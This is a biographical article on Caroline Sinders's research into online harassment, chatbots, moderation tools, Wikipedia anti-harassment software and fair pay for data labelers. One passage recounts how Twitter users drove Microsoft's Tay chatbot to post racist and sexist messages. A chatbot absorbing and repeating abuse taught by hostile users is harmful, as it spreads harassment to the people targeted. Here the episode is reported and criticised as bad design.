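# Caroline Sinders: Career and Work in Design, Art and Technology Policy

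## How did Sinders get from photography to research on online harassment?

Caroline Sinders is an American design researcher and artist who studies how online platforms and machine learning systems harm people. Design researchers study people and their problems, through interviews, observation and testing, to decide what to build or change. Machine learning systems are software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Sinders began working on online harassment as a design problem around 2014, when, by their own account, hardly any designers were doing so. They have since applied that approach at IBM, the Wikimedia Foundation and art museums, and in human rights work.

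### Photography and ITP

Sinders trained as a photographer. According to *Caroline Sinders*, an early biography from the International Center of Photography, Sinders earned a bachelor of fine arts in Photography and Imaging at New York University's Tisch School of the Arts, studying digital culture and taking portraits with a large-format camera. Sinders gave the dates as 2006 to 2010 in Snider's interview *Embedding Community in Tech*.

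Sinders learned photography during a recession, as journalism was moving online. A phone picture had become the defining image of the airliner landing in the Hudson River, and Instagram launched the year Sinders graduated. Sinders wondered what tools photographers would need online, beyond a blog template with pictures dropped into it, and what phone cameras and social media could do for protest. By 2009, as Sinders told Snider, they saw digital images as a political force and were looking at how feminists might use handheld devices to join local actions into larger movements. This part of the story relies only on Sinders's memory, though it fits the work that came next.

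Sinders was also interested early on in people who used a platform for something its makers had not planned. Sinders belonged to a group on the photo-sharing site Flickr whose members swapped clothes instead of selling them on eBay. "I knew at the time that we were misusing this platform," Sinders said in *Caroline Sinders on how talking to people improves your work* (Köerner, 2018), and found the misuse exciting. Sinders was then working as a portrait photographer and photojournalist, and also wrote, photographed and commissioned stories for their own blog, Cellar Paper.

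Sinders next attended the Interactive Telecommunications Program (ITP), a master's program at NYU that mixes art, design and technology. They told Köerner that they went there specifically to work with Clay Shirky, a writer on how the internet changes the way groups behave, and that he became their academic adviser. NYU's records don't confirm the advising, but ITP's project list for winter 2012 has Sinders in Introduction to Physical Computing and Shirky teaching Designing Conversational Spaces. The entry for Sinders's thesis is dated 13 May 2014, which puts them at ITP from autumn 2012 to spring 2014, the normal length of the program. Sinders has placed their ITP research on protest "around the time of the Arab Spring and the Green Revolution", but both began well before autumn 2012, so their interest in protest probably predated their enrolment.

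NYU ITP's *About ITP & Thesis* describes the program's mission as exploring "the imaginative uses of media and technology". Igoe (2015), who ran the physical computing courses, said in a conference talk that students learn programming, electronics and media production in their first semester. Teachers encourage students to share ideas freely and improve them by testing them on other people. In the second year, each student develops one project alone from concept to working prototype.

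Sinders's student projects varied widely. For *NYC Pie, Oh My!* Sinders planned an oven switch that would post "pie?" to Twitter whenever they baked, followed by an email inviting strangers to compete for a place at the table. *#ReadYourTags* used 100 T-shirts on a metal clothes rack as a bar graph of where Americans' clothing came from in 2010. Each color stood for a country or group of countries, and only about two percent of the clothing was made in the United States. Sinders's thesis, *NightWitches* (2014), told a story about a Soviet woman pilot in the Second World War and was built in Unity, a software package for making video games. The player wandered through a small world and found pieces of the plot in no fixed order, and a web page designed to look like a Wikipedia article held the next two levels. Sinders insisted that it was not a video game, but wanted to find out whether documentary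 storytelling could move into that medium. Through the project Sinders met independent game developers, and these connections soon mattered much more than the thesis itself.

Sinders, again from memory, credits ITP with several working habits. One, from a design class with Shirky, was to write out how people should ideally use a product, then every way it could go wrong. For a ride-sharing app, Shirky asked what happens when someone drives the car across the border and sets it on fire. Shirky also advised asking each interviewee to recommend three more people, so that a researcher with no contacts in a field could find some. One class put ITP students, who included artists, engineers and schoolteachers, on teams with students from the journalism school. Sinders told Snider that those teams had better ideas because their members' backgrounds differed so much.

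### Gamergate

Gamergate was an online harassment campaign that began in August 2014 and targeted women and others in video games. It followed years of argument over who counted as a "gamer", as more women played and critics started asking about characters and plots as well as gameplay. The campaign started after a former partner of the game developer Zoe Quinn posted a long attack on Quinn online. Participants turned the post's false allegations into a theory about corrupt games journalism. Their methods included doxxing (publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, to expose them to harm) and dogpiling (dozens or hundreds of accounts bombarding one person at once).

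Sinders has given two dates for the start of this research. In *Gamergate, Harassment and Feminist Design with Caroline Sinders*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, they put it in 2013, but in an essay published in July 2015 they wrote that they first noticed Gamergate in August 2014. The essay is much closer to the events, and the campaign got its name in August 2014, so the study of Gamergate itself began a few months after ITP, though Sinders already knew many of the people affected from making games there. By then Sinders had a day job as a user experience (UX) designer, deciding what people see and can do in software, and did the research in their free time.

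*That Time the Internet Sent a SWAT Team to My Mom's House* (Sinders, 2015; reproduced in full by Lumen Learning) describes how Sinders researched Gamergate. Almost every day, Sinders logged what its participants were doing. They interviewed fifteen people whom harassers had targeted, some with a few abusive messages and some with stalking and daily death threats, as well as five journalists and media theorists and three developers. They also compared privacy settings and filters on about ten services and met someone from Twitter. Sinders watched Gamergate's own forums without announcing it, which a fellow researcher criticized. On The Good Robot, Sinders recalled replying that an announcement would have been a very good way to get harassed. The objection is serious because research ethics normally requires consent, but the danger to the researcher is also serious.

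Sinders was more interested in how the harassment worked than in why people did it. On a message board such as Reddit, someone who starts a thread wants replies, including from strangers. Most people on Twitter wrote for their followers, even though anyone could read their posts. Gamergate participants treated Twitter as a message board. They searched for posts on their subjects and opened a thirty-person debate with whoever had written one, which looked like an attack to that person. Twitter offered very little defense. An account was either public or private, and blocking worked one account at a time, so a blocked harasser could open another.

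From this Sinders concluded that interface design affects safety. If the same hostile people can do more damage on one system than another, some of the damage comes from the system, which a designer can change. In Autostraddle's interview, Sinders called the missing element "designing consent" and argued that the networks' makers had designed for a small town and never redesigned for the city it became. Sinders proposed that Twitter let people appear public while choosing who could contact them, for example by switching off replies to a single post or shutting out accounts that were a couple of days old or had very few followers.

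The proposed filters had one rough test. In February 2015, a well-known target of Gamergate shared one of Sinders's posts, and Sinders had to block more than sixty accounts by hand. Sinders later found that the filters would have stopped all of them. This is encouraging, but it is a single episode reported by the filters' own designer, who did not say how many welcome messages they would also have stopped. The filters were still only an idea, though Sinders planned to build them as Chrome extensions.

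The South by Southwest festival in Austin let anyone vote for or against proposed panels, and a Gamergate forum drew its readers' attention to three of them, including Sinders's panel on design and harassment. In response, Sinders argued that votes in favor are enough to rank some 3,000 proposals, and that down-votes mostly let outsiders sink panels they were never going to attend. Sinders added that offering both "yes" and "no" is easier when a ballot asks only one question, though even then organizers could count abstentions instead of "no" votes.

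In *Designing Civility*, a talk from a later fellowship at BuzzFeed, Sinders said that misogyny and racism lie too deep in society for design to cure, but gave an example of what design might do. People whom Gamergate had targeted often said they felt "uncomfortable", and when Sinders asked why, they said they feared losing a job, upsetting family or being unsafe. At the time, Facebook users could remove their name tag from someone else's photo, but only the poster could take the photo down. Sinders sketched a reporting form that listed those fears so that the platform could respond to each, perhaps by hiding the picture from wider networks. Then, as in Shirky's exercise, Sinders pointed out that harassers could use the same form to flag everything a target posted.

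In an interview for Hopkinson's *Conversation with Caroline Sinders* (2024), Sinders later sorted all this into three levels of platform design. Policy design covers the rules and how users encounter them, such as having to take a screenshot because an image can't be downloaded. Technical infrastructure is what the software makes possible, such as attaching a GIF to a post. User experience design is what people see on the screen, such as the list of reasons on a reporting form. The levels interact, so fixing one may not be enough. Sinders recalls that Twitter would not accept plans made openly on Reddit as evidence of harassment on Twitter, and a better reporting button would not have changed that rule. Sinders also told Hopkinson that almost no platform had a rule against doxxing in 2012 and 2013, but that such rules are now common, largely since Gamergate.

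### Writing, teaching and a breakup service

Sinders's first widely read work on harassment was a July 2015 essay in the magazine Narratively. It was prompted by a hoax call to the police, which Sinders attributed to Gamergate, that sent a SWAT team to a relative's home. The website Boing Boing reprinted the essay a week later. Kashmir Hill, an editor at the news site Fusion, then wrote to ask for more, and Sinders later wrote a piece for the site about what to do with the online traces of a friend who has died.

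Other commissions came through Theorizing the Web, a conference where Sinders presented the harassment research. Someone there from the technology site The Verge asked Sinders for a critical review of Periscope, Twitter's live video app. This account of how the commissions came about is Sinders's own, given to Köerner. Business Insider's *Periscope's unusual new way of tackling trolls* independently confirms the Periscope article, quoting Sinders's line that streaming felt good until strangers "started talking about dicks". One practical reason Sinders wrote so much was that other researchers and Wikipedia can cite published articles.

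Sinders was also teaching with Code Liberation, a New York group that taught women to program and make video games. The group ran classes, mentoring, board game nights and "code jams". Facets, a conference on creative coding, interactive art and technology, grew out of the group and later separated from it. Sinders told Autostraddle that they had created Facets, and that interview is the only source for the claim.

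By November 2015 Sinders was presenting the design argument to researchers at the institute Data & Society. In the talk *Designing Consent into Social Networks* (2015), Sinders asked whether the structure of a system, and not only the language people use in it, makes harassment easier. A few weeks later they turned the same research into a performance, Social Media Breakup Coordinator, which grew out of the interviews with people Gamergate had targeted. A friend had told Sinders how painful it was to keep coming across a former partner on Facebook, and it sounded like what the interviewees had gone through, with many of the same design problems behind it.

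Sinders played a consultant who removes someone from a client's online life. Larson's *This ‘Social Media Breakup Coordinator’ will handle your digital split* describes the first sessions, held at the New York art space Babycastles. HuffPost Canada (2015) dates them to about the start of December. Clients paid $10, signed a legal document and filled in a 21-point quiz about whom they wanted to avoid and what they wanted their accounts to look like. Certain keywords in the answers triggered some of about twenty solutions Sinders had prepared, such as deleting an app from a phone. After a fifteen-minute conversation, Sinders wrote a "prescription" on an index card. The piece imitated machine learning, but Sinders had written all the rules by hand. Sinders had also asked therapists, crisis counselors, lawyers and developers how far to go, and dropped an early plan for something close to therapy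 because a stranger was in no position to give such personal advice.

In Splinter's *This woman will help erase your ex from your digital life*, the reporter went as a client and was told to unfollow the former partner on Facebook and to mute the partner, their mutual friends and any telling keywords on Twitter. Facebook could still announce an ex's birthday after an unfollow, and Tinder would keep suggesting the ex's friends, so someone had to deal with these reminders by hand. Sinders told Larson that the project satirized the idea that people can outsource any part of their lives, but some of the clients at Babycastles came for help with harassment on Twitter.

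## What did Sinders do at IBM Watson, the Open Lab and the Wikimedia Foundation?

### IBM Watson

Sinders began working with actual machine learning around the time of the breakup service, which only imitated it. From about 2015 until 2016 they worked at IBM Watson, a unit named after the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Its products included software for building chatbots, programs that converse in text. *Watson Assistant*, an IBM designer's account of a later version of the software, describes companies using these bots to answer customers' questions and complete tasks for them.

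In *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016), Sinders described the day job as mostly testing and designing software that let other people set up bots. According to an undated biography in The Architect's Newspaper, Sinders studied human decision-making in the development of "robotics software", which probably means the same bots.

Biographies give Sinders two job titles. The International Center of Photography uses "interaction designer", someone who designs how people operate software. The Architect's Newspaper and the 2017 festival biographies from re:publica and Gray Area use "user researcher", someone who studies how people use software and where they get stuck. Sinders was probably a designer first and a researcher later, though the duties overlapped. The photography center's biography seems to be older, because it mentions none of the articles Sinders published in 2015,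 while The Architect's Newspaper lists several of the magazines that ran them. By March 2016, Sinders was calling the job research.

At IBM, Sinders learned how people train a bot. A question such as "What is your name?" has one or two right answers, but people can ask it in many ways. The bot's makers collect these phrasings and link each to its answer. After the launch, the software matches new phrasings to the collected ones. If the bot also keeps learning from its conversations, the people who talk to it most have a lot of influence over what it says.

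On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter. Users talked to it about race and sex, and it was soon posting racist and sexist messages. Sinders published an essay on Tay the next day, arguing that Microsoft should have expected this given Twitter's history of harassment. Tay apparently had prepared replies about Eric Garner, a Black man who died after a New York police officer choked him in 2014, but none about rape, domestic violence or Gamergate. Sinders put little blame on the users, since people enjoy finding out where a machine breaks and its makers need to know. They blamed the maker for a bot that strangers could teach to be racist, and called it "bad design".

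Sinders judged Tay from outside, by its replies, and prepared answers would have caught only the abuse that used the expected words. Still, the essay added to the Gamergate research, which had dealt with screens, settings and rules. Harassers could change Tay itself by talking to it, so designers also had to think about training data. Sinders later told Köerner that they already knew they were a UX designer focused on research and infrastructure, and that choosing online harassment and machine learning as a field "solidified it all".

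### The Open Lab

Sinders's next post was a fellowship at the Open Lab, a workshop in the San Francisco bureau of the news and entertainment site BuzzFeed. According to BuzzFeed's call for applicants, *Fellowship* (2016), fellows would start that October and receive $100,000 and benefits for a year of building new tools for journalism. BuzzFeed particularly wanted proposals on virtual reality, machine learning and artificial intelligence. Sinders got the one place reserved for a joint fellow with Eyebeam, a New York nonprofit that supports artists working with technology. Fellows had to document their work and release it under open source licenses so that others could reuse it.

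The lab already had some experience with bots. BuzzFeed Open Lab's *2016 Show & Tell* (2016) describes BuzzBot, which the first group of fellows made for Facebook Messenger. BuzzFeed's reporters used it during the 2016 Republican and Democratic conventions to talk with thousands of delegates, protesters and people watching at home.

Sinders's main project, with Angelina Fabbro, was a machine learning system to reduce harassment. It used readers' comments from several news organizations and data from social media, and Eyebeam called it a "working prototype". Sinders was also building chat bots to counter abuse, but neither Eyebeam nor re:publica explained what these bots did.

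*Machine Learning Harassment*, an essay Sinders wrote for the nonprofit Tactical Tech in or after August 2017, is the best guide to how they thought such a system should work, though it doesn't describe the prototype. In general, people first label a large set of comments as abusive or acceptable, and the software learns which patterns of words go with each label. It can then sort new comments faster than any moderator. Sinders wanted it to go no further, leaving people to define harassment and decide what to do about it. The software might show moderators that 1,000 very violent messages had arrived that week and where to find them, so that they could divide up the work and prepare themselves. It might also store unfamiliar words and detect when they spread, which Sinders thought could have revealed Gamergate earlier.

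Sinders imagined a moderator's screen crowded with dials and warnings. One button would open a list of "data ingredients", like the label on a food packet, showing what data the system had learned from. A notice would tell users to check the system every few weeks because it would make mistakes.

The essay's main example was Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw group that estimates how likely people are to find a comment "toxic". It had helped moderators at The New York Times reopen comments on ten percent of the paper's articles. Lucas Dixon, one of its lead engineers, told Sinders that it wasn't good enough to moderate without human supervision. Sinders tried it on a well-known white supremacist slogan made entirely of ordinary words and judged that it had failed. The slogan's meaning depends on who uses it and why, which is hard for software to learn from the words alone.

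Sinders also surveyed more than 40 people about Perspective's scores. Those who knew machine learning understood what "42% likely" referred to, but everyday users didn't. The figure is the chance that people would call the comment toxic, not a measure of how toxic it is. Sinders mistakenly treated the score as a measure of accuracy and wrote that a score of 0 or 100 most likely meant an error, though a system can be rightly confident about an obvious insult. That a specialist made this mistake suggests the demonstration page did need better labels.

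Sinders's tool seems to have remained a prototype. Neither Sinders nor Eyebeam reported any tests with moderators, or any figures for how much abuse it caught and how many harmless comments it flagged. It also lost its most likely user. BuzzFeed announced in March 2017 that it would close the Open Lab in October because it had decided that engineers were more useful inside the newsroom (Poynter, 2017).

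Sinders was also running several smaller experiments. One used machine learning to look for patterns in photographs and locations of San Francisco's surveillance cameras, such as whether the number of cameras varied with who lived in a neighborhood. With the artist Dan Phiffer, Sinders was building prototypes of an online platform whose users would own their data collectively, using small, cheap computers called Raspberry Pis. Eyebeam quotes Sinders comparing this to "making a zine for a systems designer".

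### The Wikimedia Foundation

In April 2017, about halfway through the fellowship year, Sinders announced a move to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers and software. Sinders joined its Anti-Harassment Tools team, which built software to help editors and administrators deal with abuse. Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles and settle most disputes. In a 2015 survey by the foundation, more than half of those who had experienced harassment said they had participated less in its projects as a result. Craig Newmark Philanthropies' *Wikimedia Launches New Program To Fight Online Harassment* cites that finding as a reason for a $500,000 donation from Craigslist founder Craig Newmark.

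A reporter had sent Sinders's work to someone on the team, which led to a conversation and then interviews. In the interviews, Sinders argued for hiring a design researcher instead of a data analyst. Sinders didn't tell Köerner what the argument was, but the distinction matters because an analyst can count edits, blocks and complaints, while a researcher has to ask people about problems they were too frightened to report.

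In 2017 the team ran a survey about the Administrators' Noticeboard/Incidents, a public page where English Wikipedia's editors report one another and anyone can join the discussion. Sinders, Poore and Earley analyzed 136 responses to 23 questions, six of them open-ended, in *Reporting Problems*. More than half of the respondents had avoided reporting a problem because they thought the noticeboard would handle it badly. Almost two fifths had stayed away from the noticeboard in the past year for fear of retribution. This was true of 69 percent of women and about 40 percent of men, but only 16 women answered, so the 69 percent represents about eleven people.

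Respondents thought the noticeboard worked well for clear-cut cases. Almost three quarters said it handled copyright violations well, but almost half said it handled personal attacks poorly. Several described long-established editors whose friends came to defend them, and one feared a "boomerang", in which the crowd searches the complainant's history. Fifty-nine percent wanted structured reports. Thirty-five percent wanted a choice of ways to report, such as a mix of public and private, though one editor worried that private reports could lead to secret trials. Many also valued the page's openness because anyone could add relevant information.

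Sinders and colleagues warned that the survey wasn't scientific and couldn't represent all editors. Most respondents were experienced men from North America and Western Europe, and people who had already left Wikipedia because of harassment were unlikely to answer. The foundation promised not to impose any changes, which would need the volunteers' consensus. *Admin reports board under criticism* (Zarasophos, 2018), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, led with the finding that only 27 percent of respondents were happy with how the page handled reports.

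### The Interaction Timeline

In January 2018 Sinders told Köerner about a public tool, then in an early test version, that would compare two users "to see if someone's being stalked". They didn't name it, but it was clearly the Interaction Timeline. *Looking at different Diffs*, an entry in Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, belongs to that project and lists its wireframes (simple sketches of the screens) as assigned to Sinders.

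Wikipedia's *Tools/User interaction investigations* explains why administrators need such a tool. A harasser may spread edits over many pages and a long period, so that no single edit breaks a rule but the whole pattern does. The investigator enters two usernames and chooses a wiki, such as the English or Russian Wikipedia. The tool finds the pages both users have edited and lists their edits in chronological order, and the investigator can then see what each edit changed. Suppose one editor undoes another's work on a page about a river, then does the same a few hours later on a page about a singer. Either edit could be innocent, but twenty such pairs in a row would be hard to explain as chance.

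A person using the tool still makes the judgment, as Sinders wanted for comment moderation. Two editors with the same hobby will keep meeting on the same pages, and the tool can't distinguish them from a stalker and a target.

The team showed volunteers every step of the work and asked them which designs they preferred. Sinders joked with a coworker that if Silicon Valley's slogan was to move fast and break things, theirs was "move slowly and be nice to people". They told Köerner that the team could have released the tool in a week or two without this consultation, but it wouldn't have met the community's needs. Volunteers also submitted more than 200 ideas to the foundation's wish list for new software. More than 1,000 people voted, and engineers then worked out which of the most popular ideas they could build. Sinders admitted that the system wasn't perfect, but Twitter's and Facebook's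 users had nothing like it.

It is hard to tell how much the waiting improved the Interaction Timeline. The changes on the task tracker are small, such as less white space and a choice of ways to separate one day's edits from the next. Volunteers may have influenced larger decisions elsewhere, and administrators are more likely to trust a tool they helped design. But editors who were being followed by another editor in 2017 had to wait for the tool. "A week or two" is Sinders's estimate of how long an approach the team never tried would have taken.

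The tool came out, and Wikipedia's guide still listed it in 2024. The second version has made little progress. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Interaction Timeline V2* lists more than two dozen possible features, including support for three users and a record of when one user emails another through the site, but nobody has given the task a priority. Russian Wikipedia's arbitration committee, a panel of volunteers that rules on serious disputes, complained there that the tool returned too many irrelevant results. It counted pages that many different people use, such as discussion forums and the sandbox where they practice editing.

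A better way to report harassment has taken much longer. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update Wiki pages with information about Harassment Reporting System*, a colleague plans to meet "Caroline" on Wednesday 31 January, which must be 2018, to prepare information for editors about a new reporting system. The tracker now marks that research project as invalid. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, foundation staff were still preparing to test a basic version of an incident reporting system with users in October 2025. By then, the editors who asked for structured reports in 2017 had waited eight years, though consultation can't explain all of that delay.

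That planned meeting is the last clear evidence that Sinders was on the team. By November 2018 the team's design researcher was Claudia Lo, who signed *Reporting systems on English Wikipedia* (2018) in that role. Sinders therefore probably left between February and November 2018, after ten to nineteen months.

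## What did the fellowships produce?

The Siegel Family Endowment, a New York foundation, credits Sinders with eleven fellowships besides its own. These are the main ones, with dates where the host or Sinders has confirmed them:

- Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser: 2019
- Harvard Kennedy School, in its Digital HKS program: 2019 and 2020
- Siegel Family Endowment: 2023–24 and 2024–25
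- Google's People and Artificial Intelligence Research group (PAIR): no confirmed dates
- Weizenbaum Institute, a research institute in Berlin: no confirmed dates
- Ars Electronica AI Lab, run by an Austrian media arts organization: no confirmed dates

According to an undated biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center in Colorado, Sinders was at the Weizenbaum Institute and Ars Electronica at the same time, after her time at PAIR, Mozilla and Harvard.

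### Feminist Data Set

Sinders's longest project, Feminist Data Set, began in October 2017, before any of the dated fellowships, while Sinders was at Wikimedia. It is an attempt to build a machine learning system by hand, following intersectional feminist principles. Intersectional feminism examines how sexism combines with racism and other forms of discrimination, and draws on a concept that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in 1989.

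The idea for a feminist data set came from the BuzzFeed and Eyebeam fellowship. Sinders was compiling a dictionary of the far right's coded hate speech and realized that they could use the same structure to gather enough examples to train a machine learning system. In Schloss-Post's *Building a Feminist Data Set for a Feminist AI*, Sinders wondered what an activist could collect to counteract that language. They later told The Good Robot that they had needed a "palate cleanser" after so much white supremacy and had expected the project to be very short.

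The first workshop took place at SPACE, an arts organization in London. Participants agreed on what they meant by feminism, wrote topics on sticky notes, sorted the notes into groups such as actions and ideologies, and drafted a short manifesto to guide the collecting. Everyone had brought material, including Donna Haraway's essay on cyborgs, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and lyrics by the musician Peaches. The group debated whether each piece belonged and how to label it, and chose dominance as its theme. Sinders took the workshop to other art spaces in 2018. In Waag's *Artist Caroline Sinders on Feminist Data*, Sinders called the result "slow data, like farm-to-table data", in contrast to the usual practice of collecting as much as possible.

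Sinders's model was The Toaster Project, in which the designer Thomas Thwaites smelted iron ore and made his own plastic to build the kind of toaster a corner shop sells for $15 or $20. In Reimagining the Internet's *Caroline Sinders Wants to Design Online Spaces for Safety*, a podcast interview with Ethan Zuckerman, Sinders recalled that the misshapen toaster technically worked, though perhaps nobody should cook with it.

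Sinders wanted to do the same with a chatbot. The steps are to collect the data, label it, train the system, choose an algorithm, build the model and design the chatbot. At each step, Sinders asks whether the work is feminist and intersectional, what bias it introduces and how to remove it. Sinders at first thought mostly about the data, but later came to think that a system could treat its users fairly even if its makers had exploited the people who labeled its data, so the project had to address labor too.

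Sinders doubts that all this can produce feminist software. They told Zuckerman that their own project wouldn't be truly intersectional and that they were interested in the trade-offs, saying "I'm the experiment". They were blunter by 2023, when they told The Good Robot that they didn't think feminist technology was possible under capitalism. They don't consider even the MacBook Pro they work on a feminist tool, although its accessibility features help them.

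This makes the project hard to judge, because a failure counts as a finding. But some failures are specific enough to be useful. In *Feminist Data Set*, an essay for the Goethe-Institut in India, Sinders admits that white women and cisgender women wrote more of the collected texts than other groups did. The workshops had set no citation requirements, because publishers and scholars neglect writers of color and trans writers, but the imbalance appeared anyway. Sinders then stopped accepting texts by white women unless the texts related directly to the workshop's region.

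By the time of that essay, Sinders had reached only two steps, "data collection" and "data cleaning". Data cleaning seems to include labeling, since Sinders often mentions the two together. The results so far are workshops, essays, printed matter, a collection of texts and a labeling tool, but no trained model or chatbot. Sinders was trying to write up the findings, and thought they might end up as separate lessons from each workshop instead of one framework.

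Two students at the University of Amsterdam, Cong and Zheng (2021), tried the method in *Building a Feminist Dataset*, collecting texts about childcare. They started with Google, but searching the whole web was inefficient because intersectional feminist writing is rarely near the top of the results, so they searched within sites they already knew to be feminist. For conversational language, they used only fully public forums. They admired the project for trying to make better data, whereas most critics of algorithms only identify bias. But they saw that collecting enough text by hand would take a lot of work, and suggested recruiting a network of volunteers, modeled on the Art + Feminism events where people add women to Wikipedia.

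Their objection is hard to answer, because a few hundred carefully chosen texts can't teach a chatbot to converse. Sinders could use them to adjust an existing language model, but she would then be starting with a ready-made product trained on everything its makers had scraped from the web.

### Technically Responsible Knowledge

Mechanical Turk was the obvious tool for the labeling step. On this Amazon marketplace, clients pay people by the task for small jobs, such as saying what a picture shows. In New Design Congress' *“Technically” Responsible* (2020), Sinders and the designer Cade Diehm put its workforce at 500,000 in 2018 and average pay at about $2 an hour. Clients set the prices, and there is no minimum. One client offered 80 cents for reading a restaurant review and answering a survey, with a time limit of 45 minutes.

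Sinders decided that a feminist project couldn't use such a service. During the Mozilla fellowship, they interviewed more than a dozen gig workers, along with researchers and clients, and did about 40 hours of tasks on Mechanical Turk, timing each one. They noticed that the interface showed clients the number of tasks and the price, but not how long the work would take, so even clients who wanted to pay well accidentally set prices too low.

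Sinders responded with Technically Responsible Knowledge (TRK), released in May 2020. According to Mozilla's *TRK Wage Calculator* (2020), she made it with Diehm, the developer Ian Ardouin-Fumat and the design studio Rainbow Unicorn. It consists of a labeling tool and a wage calculator.

The labeling tool runs in a browser, and anyone can reuse its code. Clients upload images or text and must explain who they are, what the data contains and how they intend to use it. Workers read a preview, with a warning if the material is upsetting, and can accept or refuse the job. According to Distributed Design's *TRK*, workers can also choose to record who they are and where they come from. The tool writes this information in plain text at the top of the data set, so that someone who finds it years later can see who made and labeled it. At the Open Lab, Sinders had imagined a similar list of "data ingredients"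 for moderators.

The wage calculator has three sliders, for the number of images, the price per task and the time per task. The Nation's *The Very Human Labor That Powers Artificial Intelligence* gives an example with 3,200 images at 32 cents each and two minutes per image. The job pays $1,024, but a worker can label only 30 images an hour. That comes to $9.60 an hour, or less than $63 for a day with six and a half hours of tasks. The whole job would take more than sixteen such days.

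Sinders explained the six and a half hours to Zuckerman. Mechanical Turk pays nothing for a trip to the bathroom, so the team took an ordinary working day and subtracted five minutes from every hour, a 45-minute lunch and another break. They checked how often McDonald's gives breaks, because people like to say that gig work is better than flipping burgers. Then they looked for a living wage in Seattle, Amazon's home city, and found newspapers recommending about $16 an hour. They also estimated that a simple labeling task takes 20 seconds, which makes 180 an hour. The sum goes like this:

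- $16 × 8 hours = $128 a day
- $128 ÷ 6.5 hours of tasks = about $19.70 an hour
- $19.70 ÷ 180 tasks = about 11 cents a task

A worker would have to label 1,170 images to earn the $128, which Sinders conceded was still "a pretty hard day".

The TRK essay confirms only the general approach of using an eight-hour day and a living wage that depends on where the worker lives. It gives none of the other figures, and the $16 conflicts with what Sinders wrote elsewhere. Her post announcing the calculator defined a living wage "by the standards of Washington State" and then gave the state's minimum wage as around $11. Motherboard also reported that the calculator's threshold was $11. That was too low even as a minimum wage, which had reached $13.50 by 2020, and a living wage has to cover basic costs, not just meet the legal minimum. Alliance for Just Society's *The Job Gap Economic Prosperity Series*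 (2018) calculated that a single adult in King County, which includes Seattle, needed $20.66 an hour. With the same breaks and the same 20 seconds per task, $11 an hour is 7.5 cents a task and $20.66 is about 14 cents. The 11 cents is therefore a reasonable illustration but probably too low for someone in Seattle.

The calculation also depends heavily on the 20-second figure, which came mainly from the team timing themselves. If a tired worker takes 30 seconds, the day's pay falls from about $128 to $86. The calculation leaves out taxes, which are higher for freelancers in many countries, and time spent looking for the next job. Sinders told Motherboard that TRK was in alpha, an early test stage, and hoped it would act as a provocation.

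Researchers at Stanford had already built a tool that raises workers' pay, described in *Fair Work* (Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein, 2019). A client adds one line of code to a task on Mechanical Turk. The software then asks workers how long the task took, combines their answers and automatically pays a bonus if they earned less than the minimum wage. Its estimates were more accurate than the clients' own, and the times workers reported were close to those the researchers observed. This solves TRK's timing problem, although the tool aims for a minimum wage, not a living wage. TRK has the advantage of showing clients the problem of low pay before they set a price, but neither tool can stop a client from choosing to pay less.

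Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built a different kind of tool, Turkopticon, so that workers could rate clients and warn one another. By 2013 it was getting 100,000 page views a month. Irani and Silberman later objected to press stories that presented them as inventive rescuers and the workers as helpless. Coverage of TRK has some of the same slant, since it follows Sinders discovering the workers' situation. Sinders interviewed workers and did the job, but the team chose the wage and the timings. Sinders told The Nation that they were more interested in reaching small start-ups, research labs and artists than in giving workers an advocacy tool.

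The TRK essay is more ambitious than the calculator. At workshops in 2019, Sinders asked people from more than ten countries to redesign Mechanical Turk along intersectional feminist lines. Participants struggled to do this while keeping it a for-profit company, and suggested putting such a service in a public library, local government or a large nonprofit. Sinders and Diehm also proposed cooperatives and concluded that better tools would not be enough.

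### Harassed journalists

At Harvard, Sinders again studied online harassment, this time of journalists, who can't easily leave a platform because they need it to find and report news. Sinders and Vandinika Shukla led the study with Elyse Voegeli in 2019 and 2020. They described it in a 2021 article for Slate, which TVNewsCheck reprinted as *Some Very Simple Ways Platforms Could Better Protect Journalists From Harassment*.

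The team surveyed 230 designers and 81 journalists, and interviewed 31 journalists from 16 places, including Iran, Nigeria, Guatemala and Hong Kong. They held two workshops in Mexico City, where 20 journalists helped design new features.

The journalists' harassers included governments, terrorist organizations, white supremacists and ordinary readers, often from the journalist's own city. They sent death and rape threats, tried to hack accounts and published private details. Some campaigns grew so large that Twitter listed them among its trending topics. When many journalists reported antisemitic abuse or serious threats, the platform replied that this was not harassment. Facebook treated journalists as public figures and so protected them less than private individuals. Facebook strengthened its rules in September 2020, but most of the journalists said the harassment continued.

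Sinders and Shukla wanted platforms to create a category between "public" and "private", so that journalists could get stronger privacy settings without appearing to have shut down their accounts. During Gamergate, harassers had taken a locked account as a sign that they had won. Sinders and Shukla also wanted journalists to be able to delete posts that tagged them, block or report many accounts at once, and save a harassment report as a draft while they gathered evidence. One report could include links from several sites, to address Twitter's past refusal to consider plans made on Reddit. A journalist at a workshop, whose own name had become a trending hashtag, wanted more specific options for reporting hashtags, such as doxxing, because the only choices were spam and harmful.

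The article gives no percentages from either survey, so it is better evidence of what journalists face than of how often they face it. Most of the proposals would help anyone under attack. The special category for journalists is harder to implement, because someone has to decide who counts as a journalist, and in some of these countries the government is itself harassing journalists and would want to influence that decision.

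### Slack

The Slate article opened with Slack, a workplace chat program that Sinders had begun campaigning about two years earlier, after a friend who was getting creepy messages from a coworker asked how to block him. Sinders reported in Quartz's *Slack doesn’t care that you can’t block a workplace harasser* that Slack had no way to block or mute anyone and that the company considered such a feature unproductive. In September 2019 Sinders started a petition, which had 378 signatures about a week later, according to The Next Web's *Should Slack introduce a block button to mute harassers* (2019). The petition argued that a block button would protect victims without changing any employer's policy. Sinders also told Zuckerman that activists, alumni groups and friends use Slack, so designing it only for offices made little sense.

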